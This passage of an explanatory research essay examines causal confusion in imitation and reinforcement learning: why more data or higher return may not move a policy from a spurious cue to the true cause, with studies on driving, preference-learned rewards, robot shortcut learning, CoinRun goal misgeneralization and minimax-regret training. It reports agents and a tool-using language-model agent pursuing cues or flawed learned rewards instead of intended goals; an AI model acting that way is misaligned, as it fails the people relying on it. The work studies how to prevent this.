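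These comparisons bear on the disagreement between the causal account and the covariate-shift account. The reward-based search added no demonstrations, so the original ones were enough for the policy to act well once it stopped using the previous action. DAgger also worked, although it kept the previous action in the input and instead added situations in which following it was a mistake. The failure therefore depended on both a misleading input and the absence of cases that would have exposed it, and removing either was enough. For an engineer, the two fixes differ mainly in the resources they require, and on Hopper, hiding the cue took far fewer than covering the histories in which it fails.

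The less demanding route needs disentangled inputs, each representing a separate factor, as de Haan and colleagues' proposition also assumed. For Atari, the researchers first trained a network to compress each screen image into 30 or 50 numbers that vary as independently as possible. This compression lowered the reward somewhat even without the misleading symbol. To test how much the assumption matters, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs by a fixed random rotation, so that each resulting number combined all three. After 30 episodes of search by reward, the return was −145 with the mixed inputs and −137 with the unmixed ones. After 20 questions to the expert, it was −165 with the mixed inputs and −140 with the unmixed ones.

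Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, describe a method that needs no rewards or questions to the expert but still needs disentangled inputs. It randomizes the starting conditions of each demonstration and keeps an input only if some starting condition is statistically linked both to that input and to what the expert does soon afterwards. In the car example, an engineer would vary where the pedestrian stands when the recording begins. The driver's braking depends on that position, but the lamp's state in the first image does not, because nobody has braked yet, so the method would hide the lamp. Under its assumptions, the method never hides a true cause, though it may leave some spurious cues visible. Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on two small simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and reaching with an arm.

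## Does more data of the same kind move a policy from the cue to the cause?

Randomizing the starting conditions changes what the demonstrations contain, but most engineers with a failing policy take the simpler step of recording more demonstrations in the same way as before. Whether this helps depends on how often the cue or the cause appears without the other in the recordings, and on how well the policy can detect the cause.

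### When the cue and the cause never disagree

Compare two rules, one that follows the cue and one that follows the cause. After $N$ demonstrations, the evidence for the second rule over the first is the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda_N=\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_{\text{cause}}(a_i\mid o_i)}{p_{\text{cue}}(a_i\mid o_i)},$$

where each $p$ is the probability that a rule gives to the action the expert took. If both rules recommend the same action in every demonstration, every factor is 1, and the product is 1 for ten demonstrations or ten million. Which rule the network ends up with then depends on other things, such as its starting weights or which feature it learns faster.

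Two examples are the cup that always stood beside the bowl and the pen-holder demonstrations of Zhao and colleagues, all recorded at a table 80 cm high. Another thousand demonstrations at that table would have contained no information about other heights. They would not have favored the cue either, because the ratio would have stayed at 1. On this argument, reliance on the cue should persist, but there is no reason to expect it to grow.

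### When they disagree now and then

Suppose instead that the cue and the cause disagree in a fraction $e$ of demonstrations. A set of $N$ independent demonstrations then contains $eN$ distinguishing cases on average, and contains none with probability $(1-e)^N$. If $e$ is 1%, a set of 100 contains none with probability 0.37. A set of 1,000 contains ten on average, and the probability that it contains none is about 1 in 23,000.

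Even one case in which the cue and the cause call for different actions is strong evidence of which one the expert follows. If the expert makes a mistake 5% of the time, one such case in which the expert follows the cause multiplies the likelihood ratio in favor of the cause by $0.95/0.05=19$, and two multiply it by 361. A learner that directly compared following the cue with following the cause would need only a few hundred demonstrations to tell them apart.

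A neural network doesn't compare rules in this way, because training lowers its *average* error. If the cue is wrong on 1% of examples, following it adds the same average error whether there are a hundred examples or a hundred thousand, so the benefit of switching to the cause stays the same. But a network that keeps following the cue has more exceptions to memorise as the data grows, and at some point learning the cause is probably easier. How much data that takes is an empirical question.

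The calculation also requires the demonstrations to be independent. Ten recordings of the same junction may provide little more information than one. If the new recordings contain fewer rare events than the old ones, $e$ falls as the dataset grows.

### When the policy sees the cause poorly

In the earlier example of the gauge and the noisy view of the traffic, the best predictor put a weight of 0.80 on the gauge, even though the gauge differed slightly from the cause in nearly every example. More data of the same kind only make the estimate of that weight more precise. With $N$ examples, the standard error is $0.4/\sqrt N$, so the estimate is typically within about 0.04 of 0.80 after 100 examples and within 0.004 after 10,000.

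The example of the copier and the reader involved a similar condition for two possible actions. In general, if the cue indicates the wrong action in a fraction $e$ of examples, and the policy misreads the cause in a fraction $\varepsilon$, independently, the most accurate policy follows the cue whenever

$$\varepsilon>e.$$

More data of the same kind do not change $e$. They can lower $\varepsilon$ if the misreadings come from an undertrained image encoder, as may have happened in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, but not below the minimum set by the sensors. This is why no amount of recorded play helps Ortega and colleagues' slot-machine player.

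Some earlier results could have more than one explanation. De Haan and colleagues' policies with the previous action as input needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. This could be because examples that distinguish the cue from the cause were rare, or because the policies read the cause poorly from their input. In Mark and colleagues' button-pressing task, the distinguishing examples are missed presses, which experts rarely produce, and those few examples are spread across many possible histories.

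### A hundred hours of driving in one town

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla and colleagues measured the effect of data quantity directly by training networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving in the CARLA simulator. Each network received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". The expert they imitated was a program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian. It drove in a single town with 2.9 km of road, in four kinds of weather.

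In most settings, ten hours gave the best results. The table shows the percentage of test drives in which the car reached its destination in time and without a collision.

| Test setting | Empty roads, 10 h | Empty roads, 100 h | Regular traffic, 10 h | Regular traffic, 100 h | Dense traffic, 10 h | Dense traffic, 100 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97.3 | 96.3 | 83.3 | 87.3 | 42.7 | 41.7 |
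| New weather | 98.7 | 98.7 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 47.3 | 38.0 |
| New town | 66.0 | 72.3 | 49.7 | 49.0 | 23.0 | 21.0 |
| New town and weather | 90.7 | 55.3 | 56.7 | 42.7 | 24.7 | 12.7 |

The large losses are in the bottom row. On empty roads and in regular traffic, they come from cars running out of time. These timeouts rose from 4% to 42% of drives on empty roads and from 6% to 28% in regular traffic, where collisions became less frequent.

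Codevilla and colleagues attribute many of these failures to what they call the inertia problem, in which a speed of zero becomes a cue for not accelerating. The share of drives that failed after the car had stood still for at least eight seconds grew with the hours of training data. To make the network depend less on the speed it was given, they also trained it to predict the car's speed from the image. With ten hours of data, success on empty roads in the new town and weather then rose from 66% to 90%.

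The cases that distinguish the cue from the cause are the moments when a stopped car should start. Codevilla and colleagues argue that common behaviors accumulate faster than variety. But the ten hours were a subset of the hundred. If that subset was representative, restarts made up the same share of both sets and were ten times as numerous in the larger one. A likelier explanation may be that all the restarts took place in the same few streets. A network could learn to start at those junctions by their appearance, and more hours would only give it more practice there.

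The red-light violations fit this explanation. On empty roads in the training town and weather, the share of red lights that the car ran fell from 47% with ten hours of training data to 27% with a hundred. In the new town and weather, it rose from 64% to 78%. The network had apparently learned more about traffic lights, but what it learned depended on the surroundings.

Other results from the same experiments are less favorable to the claim that more data do harm. In the new town under familiar weather, timeouts on empty roads fell from 12.7% to 7.7%. The ten-hour network did better in the new town when the weather was also new (90.7%, against 66.0% in familiar weather), which is hard to explain and makes the later drop from 90.7% less convincing. Success also varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Networks that were not pretrained on ImageNet, a large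 collection of labelled photographs, mostly improved a little with more hours of data, though they stayed below the best results with pretraining. Inertia failures became more common even in those networks, so a policy can evidently improve overall while one kind of failure gets worse.

### Fifty thousand comparisons

A policy trained by reward can inherit a spurious cue from the reward itself, if that reward was learned from data. In preference learning, a person says which of two runs, $A$ or $B$, is better, and a network learns a reward $r$ that fits the answers:

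$$P(B\text{ preferred to }A)=\frac{\exp r(B)}{\exp r(A)+\exp r(B)}.$$

A policy then learns to maximize $r$. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term "reward confusion" for causal confusion that arises during reward learning.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, generated the preferences from a known true reward, so they could compare the learned reward with it. In three simulated tasks, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon, reach a target, or scratch an itch on a person's arm. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of policies trained on the true reward and of policies trained on rewards learned from different numbers of comparisons.

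| Task | 780 | 7,140 | 52,326 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 5.7 | 43.7 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Reaching | 4.0 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Scratching | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

With the most data, the learned rewards correctly predicted 93% to 98% of held-out comparisons. But in all three tasks, they ranked the poor policies they produced above the good ones.

In the feeding task, nearly every run approached the mouth from the front. The learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth when it should have used the absolute distance, so it kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head. Runs that go behind the head would distinguish the two, but the data contained few if any. The steady improvement from 5.7% to 60.3% is what one would expect if larger datasets included more of these runs, although Tien and colleagues did not count them. The datasets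 also grew less than the number of comparisons suggests. The researchers compared every possible pair of runs, so the 67-fold increase in comparisons (from 780 to 52,326) came from only an eightfold increase in runs (from 40 to 324).

In the scratching task, the problem looks more like difficulty recognizing the cause. The network received all the information it needed, but it had to recognize a scratch from a combination of contact, movement and limited force. More comparisons made almost no difference, but performance rose sharply once the researchers added a single input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

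More data did correct the learned reward in a fourth task, in which a HalfCheetah robot had to run. The true reward there depended almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the inputs. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for a poor policy than for a good one. With 7,140, it was about equal for the two, and with 52,326, it was clearly higher for the good one.

Adding cases that distinguish the cue from the cause doesn't always work. In each round of training, Tien and colleagues took ten runs from the current policy, compared them with each other and with the older runs, and retrained both the reward and the policy. The new runs should have included the situations that the reward scored wrongly, but performance was still poor after 50 rounds. They describe the test as preliminary. One possible reason for the poor performance is that the new cases remained a small share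 of the data.

### A million robot episodes

Open X-Embodiment combines many separately recorded datasets into a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator. All three went to pick up a can of cola instead. The spoon task and the can came from different datasets in the collection.

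Xing and colleagues attribute such failures to fragmentation. Each constituent dataset has its own rooms, camera positions and tasks, so the background can reveal which dataset an image resembles and therefore which tasks are likely. They measure the link between task $u$ and viewpoint $v$ by their mutual information, scaled by their entropies:

$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}.$$

Suppose two datasets of equal size share no tasks and no viewpoints, and within each dataset the two are independent. The viewpoint then identifies the dataset, which is exactly one bit of information about the task. If $C$ is the sum of the entropies of tasks and viewpoints within the two datasets, $H(u)+H(v)=2+C/2$, so

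$$\bar I(u,v)=\frac{4}{C+4}.$$

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the formula. With one task and one viewpoint per dataset, $C=0$ and the link is 1. With five equally common tasks and five viewpoints per dataset, $C\approx9.3$ and the link is 0.30. The viewpoint still gives one bit of information about the task, but it no longer determines the action, so the network has to use something else to choose among the five tasks.

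A second formula in the paper gives an upper bound on the link when the datasets overlap. The bound is zero once both contain all the same tasks and viewpoints. As stated, this can't hold in general, because it doesn't account for how often each combination occurs. For example, with two tasks and two viewpoints, each dataset might use its own task and its own viewpoint 99% of the time each. The datasets then overlap completely, but the link is still 0.86, because only 2% of examples break the usual pairing of task and viewpoint.

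Xing and colleagues trained policies in simulation on data that paired one range of viewpoints with one set of object positions and another range with another set, then tested them on the opposite pairings. When the viewpoints within each range varied little or the two ranges were far apart, policies could fail every time. They had some success when the viewpoints varied more within each range or the ranges were closer together. Even the pretrained π0 showed this pattern. But variety also did harm when it was tied to the task. When the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten and gave each task its own, one policy's success rate dropped to zero.

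They also fine-tuned π0 on a real arm, using demonstrations in which each of two cameras recorded a different object. When they reversed the pairing, the policy succeeded in 20% of trials and often carried out the task paired with that camera in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, and success rose to 75%. The new demonstrations never showed either of the first two objects from the other camera, so it was apparently enough to show that one camera view could go with two different tasks.

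Xing and colleagues conclude that adding more data with the same fragmentation can make policies generalize worse. Their experiments support the claim about fragmentation better than the claim about quantity, because they varied the composition of the data but never its amount alone. Adding the third object changed the composition and also increased the number of demonstrations. A control with the same number of extra demonstrations of the first two objects would have separated the two effects.

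### Half the demonstrations, nearly twice the success

If composition matters more than quantity, discarding the right demonstrations should help. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) removed half of the demonstrations in the bookshelf experiment, where a white background usually accompanied the horizontal pull. This rebalanced the data and raised success from 11 of 25 trials (44%) to 21 of 25 (84%).

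To choose which demonstrations to discard, they ran the first policy on the task and estimated how much each demonstration had raised the probability of each action the policy took. For each demonstration, they added the estimates from successful trials and subtracted those from failed ones, then removed the demonstrations with the lowest totals. Nobody specified that the background mattered, but the method picked out horizontal pulls against white for removal.

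Removing data did not help by itself. Two other selection methods, which favored demonstrations that seemed high quality, helped very little. They tended to keep the horizontal pulls because those varied less.

Filtering can raise the share of distinguishing cases, but it cannot create new ones. In an invented example, 80 demonstrations consist of 30 horizontal and 10 vertical pulls against white, and 10 horizontal and 30 vertical pulls against another color. The motion goes against the color in 20 of them. Discarding 20 of the horizontal pulls against white and 20 of the vertical pulls against the other color leaves ten of each kind, which keeps all 20 distinguishing cases and raises their share from 25% to 50%. This would not help a learner that weighed the evidence for each rule, but it would greatly help a policy that misjudged whether a book lay on top in 30% of cases. Following the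 color was that policy's best option when the color was wrong 25% of the time, but not when it is wrong 50% of the time.

The bookshelf result is therefore good evidence that the share of distinguishing cases matters, not only their number. It is weaker evidence about robustness in general, because Agia and colleagues tested the policy only against white. They also found tasks in which quantity mattered more. On the simulated task of placing a square piece on a peg, removing almost any demonstration lowered success, whereas about 15% of the data was enough for lifting an object.

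### Varying quantity and composition separately

An experiment to settle this would vary the number of demonstrations and the rate of distinguishing cases independently. The simulated viewpoints of Xing and colleagues would suit this well, because a program can pair viewpoints with object positions at any rate. The important comparison is between datasets with the same number of distinguishing cases, such as 200 demonstrations at a rate of 10%, 2,000 at 1% and 20,000 at 0.1%, which each contain about 20. If only the number matters, the three policies should rely on the viewpoint equally. If the rate matters, reliance should increase with the size of the dataset. Reliance could also decrease with size, if the additional demonstrations mainly help the network locate the object more accurately.

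Datasets with no distinguishing cases would serve as a control, since their size should make no systematic difference. The experimenters could also blur the object to different degrees, to test whether policies switch from the cue to the cause when they misread the cause less often than the cue is wrong. They would need several training runs per dataset, because Codevilla and colleagues' results varied so much with the random seed. They would also need to separate dataset size from training length, because the same number of passes over a larger dataset gives a network more updates. To measure reliance directly, they would need to change the viewpoint while keeping the object in place.

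## Why maximizing return gives no reason to prefer the cause

If a cue always accompanies a cause, more recordings cannot separate them. Reinforcement learning has the same limit, even though the agent tries things out for itself and only the cause earns the reward. Training scores a policy by its return, which depends only on what the policy does in the situations it reaches during training.

To make this precise, call one configuration of the environment a level, written $\theta$. A maze with a particular layout of walls is a level. Training draws levels from a distribution $\Lambda$. In level $\theta$, the probability that policy $\pi$ produces the episode $\tau$, a sequence of states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, is

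$$P_\pi(\tau\mid\theta)=P(s_0\mid\theta)\prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,\theta),$$

and the expected return is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\Big[\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau\mid\theta)\,R(\tau)\Big],$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the episode's return.

Suppose a second policy, $\pi'$, acts exactly as $\pi$ does in every state $\pi$ can reach in the training levels, and differently everywhere else. Both policies start in the same states and choose the same actions there, so they reach the same next states, and so on to the end of the episode. Each episode therefore has the same probability under both policies, so $J(\pi)=J(\pi')$, even if one policy follows the cue and the other follows the cause.

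A better optimizer finds policies with a higher $J$, but it has no basis for choosing between two policies with the same $J$. Exploration doesn't help either if the cue and the cause coincide throughout the training levels, because the agent never encounters a case where they don't.

Like the likelihood argument for demonstrations, the return argument does not favor the cue, so it explains why reliance might persist but not why it would grow. Watching the policy more closely during training doesn't settle whether it relies on the cue. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well past behavior can predict what an agent will do in a new environment, even assuming that a model of the world guides the agent.

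### The coin at the end of the level

In the standard demonstration, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end. They still got past the obstacles, but used that skill to pursue something other than the rewarded goal, which is what "goal misgeneralization" means. When the coin's position was random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents ignored it much less often.

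*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes a similar failure in language-model agents trained to use tools with reinforcement learning. In training, factual questions came with a pair of answer tags and typically required a web search, while mathematics questions required a Python interpreter. When the researchers appended the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web instead of running code.

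### What decides instead

If two policies earn the same return, which one the learner finds depends on its bias, meaning the tendency of its network and training algorithm to find some rules more readily than others. Langosco and colleagues expect the policy to follow a cue instead of the cause when the cue is easier to learn, for example because it is a simpler feature or because following it produces feedback more often.

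Whether agents favor color or shape is hard to predict from one setup to the next. In one maze experiment, agents learned to reach a yellow line. When offered a yellow gem and a red line, they chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes and found that shape usually influenced their later choices more than color did. Both studies trained networks on images with the same learning algorithm.

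Earlier training also affects which features an agent values. Some of Brown and Young's agents learned to reach one object and later learned to reach another, and they continued to value features of the first object even when the second did not share them. The agents' preferences were also fairly consistent. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs, even though the training reward did not require this consistency.

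### A cue that is wrong in one level out of a hundred

In the cases so far, the cue and the cause have coincided exactly. In practice, a few training levels may separate them, and a policy that follows the cue earns less return on those levels. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) worked out how much less in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the reward so that the return in any level lies between 0 and 1. Let $\pi^*$ do as well as possible in every level, and let $\pi_{\text{cue}}$ follow the cue everywhere. Write $V_{\text{same}}$ for a policy's average return in the levels where cue and cause agree, and $V_{\text{diff}}$ for its average return in the distinguishing levels. The two policies earn the same where cue and cause agree, so

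$$J(\pi_{\text{cue}})=(1-\alpha)V_{\text{same}}(\pi^*)+\alpha V_{\text{diff}}(\pi_{\text{cue}})\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\alpha V_{\text{diff}}(\pi^*)\;\ge\;J(\pi^*)-\alpha.$$

If 1% of levels are distinguishing, following the cue lowers expected return by at most 0.01, even if the policy earns nothing in those levels. An engineer who saw a return of 0.94 where 0.95 was possible would probably not suspect anything.

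The paper's first theorem follows from this calculation. Real training stops short of the best possible return, so suppose it ends with a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, that policy may follow the cue everywhere. Suppose that following the cue lowers the return by more than $C$ in each distinguishing level, and that such levels make up a share $\beta$ of those met in use. The policy's return in use is then more than $\beta C$ below the best possible. With $\alpha=0.01$, $\beta=1$ and $C=0.5$, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training loses more than 0.5 in use.

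The theorem shows only that this can happen, because it does not account for the learner's bias. Better optimization can still help. The policy in the example loses more than $\alpha C=0.005$ in training, so an optimizer that came within 0.005 of the best return could not select it. Training return is exactly equal for the policy that uses the cue and the one that uses the cause only when $\alpha$ is zero.

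Coming that close is difficult because the training signal against the cue shrinks along with $\alpha$. The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the network's weights, is an average over levels:

$$\nabla J=(1-\alpha)\,\nabla V_{\text{same}}+\alpha\,\nabla V_{\text{diff}}.$$

Only the second term penalizes following the cue, and its weight is $\alpha$. In the paper's experiments, ordinary training drew a fresh batch of 256 levels for each round of updates. When $\alpha$ is 1%, two or three levels in each batch are distinguishing. At 0.001%, the lowest positive share tested, a distinguishing level appears about once every 390 batches, or about 16 times in a training run of 200 million steps. Updates on the other batches do not penalize following the cue.

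### Training where the policy does worst

The cost of following the cue is small only on average. In a single distinguishing level it may be large, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose judging policies by their worst level. They measure performance by regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

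The goal of minimax-regret training is to find the policy whose largest regret is as small as possible. It is like a game in which an adversary chooses levels to raise the agent's regret and the agent tries to lower it. If the agent ignores the cheese in a maze and runs to the corner, the adversary chooses mazes with the cheese elsewhere until the agent learns to go to the cheese.

The second theorem is that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return under *any* distribution of levels. Because policies observe which level they are in, some policy acts optimally in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has an average regret of at most $\varepsilon$ under any distribution. This bound does not depend on the share $\alpha$, because the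 worst case is taken over all levels, however rare.

Judging a policy by its lowest *return* would not have the same effect. An adversary that minimizes return can choose mazes where walls block every path to the cheese. When the researchers tried this, such mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's collection in most runs, and the agents learned almost nothing. Every policy has zero regret in an unsolvable maze, so maximizing regret does not favor such mazes.

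Three environments were built to test the theory, each a 13 by 13 grid with a mouse as the agent. In each, the share of distinguishing levels ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last column shows the approximate share ordinary training needed before the mouse reliably pursued the rewarded goal.

| Environment | Rewarded goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
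|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the mouse still did well in the usual levels. In the distinguishing levels, it went to the corner or the dish, or collected more keys than it could use, so lack of skill does not explain its low scores there.

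The researchers compared ordinary training, which drew levels at random from a fixed mixture, with two approximations to minimax-regret training. Robust prioritized level replay stores 4,096 levels in which the agent's estimated regret is high and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to the stored levels, such as adding a wall. Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. One version computed it exactly by solving the maze, which is rarely possible outside a toy problem. The other used the highest return the agent had achieved in that level.

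In Cheese in the Corner, when 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese, while ordinary training still produced mice that went to the corner. Some regret-based methods succeeded at lower shares, and ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three environments at every share above zero. As intended, distinguishing levels made up far more of the adversary's choices than of the original mixture.

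The researchers also kept the walls and the starting position fixed and moved the cheese through 122 positions. This is close to a direct test of reliance, because only the cause changes. More advanced methods reached the cheese in more positions, but still failed in some.

Regret-based training took about twice as long because the adversary must try levels before choosing them. Training the ordinary method for longer did not close the gap. After 200 million steps in Cheese on a Dish, with 0.1% of levels distinguishing, ordinary training gradually stopped producing mice that followed the dish. With a smaller share of such levels, it improved little. Even after 1.5 billion steps, it had not matched what most regret-based methods achieved within 200 million.

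The thresholds in the table depend partly on how the input is encoded. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers wrote the dish's position into the mouse's input six times and the cheese's position only once, which made the dish easier to learn. With a single copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust at small shares. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more prone to follow the dish but hardly affected the regret-based methods. The rewards were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the learner's bias matters when the return barely distinguishes the policies.

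### Where minimax regret failed

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible return from the agent's own record. An agent rarely achieves a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so its best result so far understates what is possible. The estimated regret is then small, and the adversary passes over the levels that the agent most needs. Better estimates may help. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, and proposed one that identified them better.

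Every method except ACCEL with exact regret eventually failed as distinguishing levels became rarer. An adversary can replay a level only after finding it. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could move a wall but could not move the cheese out of the corner. When its changes could move the cheese, ACCEL succeeded even with no distinguishing levels in the original mixture.

According to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, the approach requires that the engineer can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct there. A reward learned from human comparisons may be wrong, as when the spoon earned more reward for passing behind the person's head. The guarantee also weakens if the agent can't observe everything relevant about the level. Two levels may look alike but require different actions, so that no policy does well in both. Some regret is then unavoidable, and once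 the agent's regret in other levels falls below that amount, minimax-regret training gives it no reason to improve further there.

### Robustness requires a causal model

Minimax regret is a way to make a policy robust. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) instead describes what any robust policy must have learned, regardless of how it was trained. The paper considers an agent that observes some variables and makes a decision, whose value depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. The environment then shifts through changes to individual variables, such as forcing a variable to a fixed value, moving an object by a fixed distance, or applying one such change with some probability.

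They prove that, for almost all such tasks, if an agent makes the best decision under every shift of this kind, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect the outcome. If the agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under each shift, one can reconstruct an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good decisions under all these shifts.

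The proof looks for the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a driver approaches a crossing that is out of sight and has to choose between stopping and going. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. A pedestrian is there with probability $q$. Someone tells the driver that, with probability $p$, they will put a pedestrian on the crossing, and otherwise leave things as they are. The best choice changes from going to stopping when

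$$p+(1-p)\,q=\tfrac12.$$

If the driver switches at $p=0.375$, then $q$ must be 0.2. If the procedure is repeated with the walk signal forced on and the driver switches at $p=1/6$, then forcing the signal on raises the probability of a pedestrian to 0.4. If forcing the dashboard lamp on leaves the switching point at 0.375, the driver is acting as if the lamp has no effect on pedestrians. An observer can therefore infer answers to causal questions from the driver's decisions, without asking the driver those questions directly.

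A policy that mistakes the lamp for a cause must therefore do badly under some shift, but training may not replace it with a better one. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, a problem the MountainCar recordings illustrated.

The theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image, so it excludes the mazes and most other uses of reinforcement learning. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents whose actions do change their environment. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. An agent without this information has a harder task, so it still needs whatever knowledge the agent in the theorem needs. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers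 such an agent, which observes only its own run and must hold any model of its environment in memory.

### Would broad training supply the shifts?

If robustness requires a causal model, training in enough different environments might produce one. Richens and Everitt suggest that agents trained for reward across many environments have an incentive to learn a causal model, because they can't generalize without it. The evidence from CoinRun is encouraging. Randomizing the coin's position in 2% of levels made a large difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level later found coins anywhere in it, so training did not have to cover every position the agents would encounter in use.

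Variety in the training levels helps only if it separates the cue from the cause. CoinRun's levels differed widely in layout even when the coin was always at the end of the level. In Cheese in the Corner, each of the 168 squares outside the corner may or may not contain a wall, which allows more than $10^{50}$ layouts. If the cheese is in the corner in all of them, they provide no evidence against going to the corner.

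Moving the cheese a little may not be enough either. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region around one corner, their agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran a similar test, using distinguishing levels with the cheese in a square region around the corner. Ordinary training did poorly at every region size they tested, while regret-based methods succeeded in some cases. It is unclear why CoinRun needed so much less variety than the mazes.

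Covering every possible shift would take enormous resources. A variable with two values can be shifted in four ways: it can stay as it is, take either value permanently, or have its values swapped. If shifts can combine, 20 such variables allow $4^{20}$ of them, or about a trillion. The theorem requires good decisions under all of these and under random mixtures of them. A policy needs far fewer shifts to give up one particular cue, and Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned part of the causal model. But *General agents contain world models* (2025) concludes from a related theorem that training an agent to generalize across a wide range of real tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, which confounding and limited data make difficult.

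Even if training includes the right shifts, averaging can hide failures on the rare ones. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average, over a specified family of tests. In one version, the agent bets on how often an action will lead from one state to another in $n$ attempts. From these bets, one can estimate the probability of each transition, with an average error of at most about

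$$\frac{t}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\bar\delta}{c},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average regret, and $t$ and $c$ are constants that depend on how close a bet must be to even before the proof disregards it.

Using average regret makes the result more realistic, since engineers usually measure averages, but it brings back the problem of the rare distinguishing level. An agent could bet wrongly on every test that concerns a particular 1% of the transitions and still have an average regret of at most 0.01. The bound would still hold, because the error in the estimated model is also an average. Nayebi also notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between states if the tests never require it.

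Broad training therefore works well against a spurious cue if someone has thought to vary that cue often enough. In the corner maze, an adversary can reduce the share of levels in which the cue must vary from about 10% to 1% or less. Someone must still make that variation possible, as the experimenters did by letting ACCEL move the cheese.

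## Does rising return weaken the cue or strengthen it?

Return does not distinguish a cause from a cue that always accompanies it, so rising return might leave a policy's reliance on the cue unchanged. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) argue in *Bad Habits* that reliance can also grow, through what they call policy confounding. As a policy improves, its behavior usually becomes more regular, which makes otherwise independent features correlated. In CoinRun, the designers created the cue by putting the coin at the end of the level, whereas in policy confounding the agent's own behavior creates it.

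### The Frozen T-Maze

At the start of this maze, the agent sees a signal that is either green or purple. It then has to walk to the right-hand end, where there is a green goal and a purple goal. Reaching the goal that matches the signal gives a reward of 1, and reaching the other gives -1. Each step gives -0.1, so shorter routes are better. The agent sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its input also includes its recent observations, so the signal remains available later.

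An agent that wanders at random needs the signal when it reaches the end, because its location doesn't reveal which color it saw. But if it learns to take the upper path after green and the lower path after purple, its location does reveal the color. It can then ignore the signal after the first move and still reach the right goal every time.

Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the path that goes with its color. While the agent chooses at random, $p$ is 0.5 and location carries no information about the signal. As $p$ rises, the share of distinguishing episodes, those in which location and signal disagree, shrinks as $1-p$. At $p=0.99$, they make up one episode in a hundred, and location carries 0.92 bits of information about the one-bit signal. Here the agent's own improvement reduces the share of distinguishing cases, whereas in the cheese mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues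 that share stayed fixed under ordinary training.

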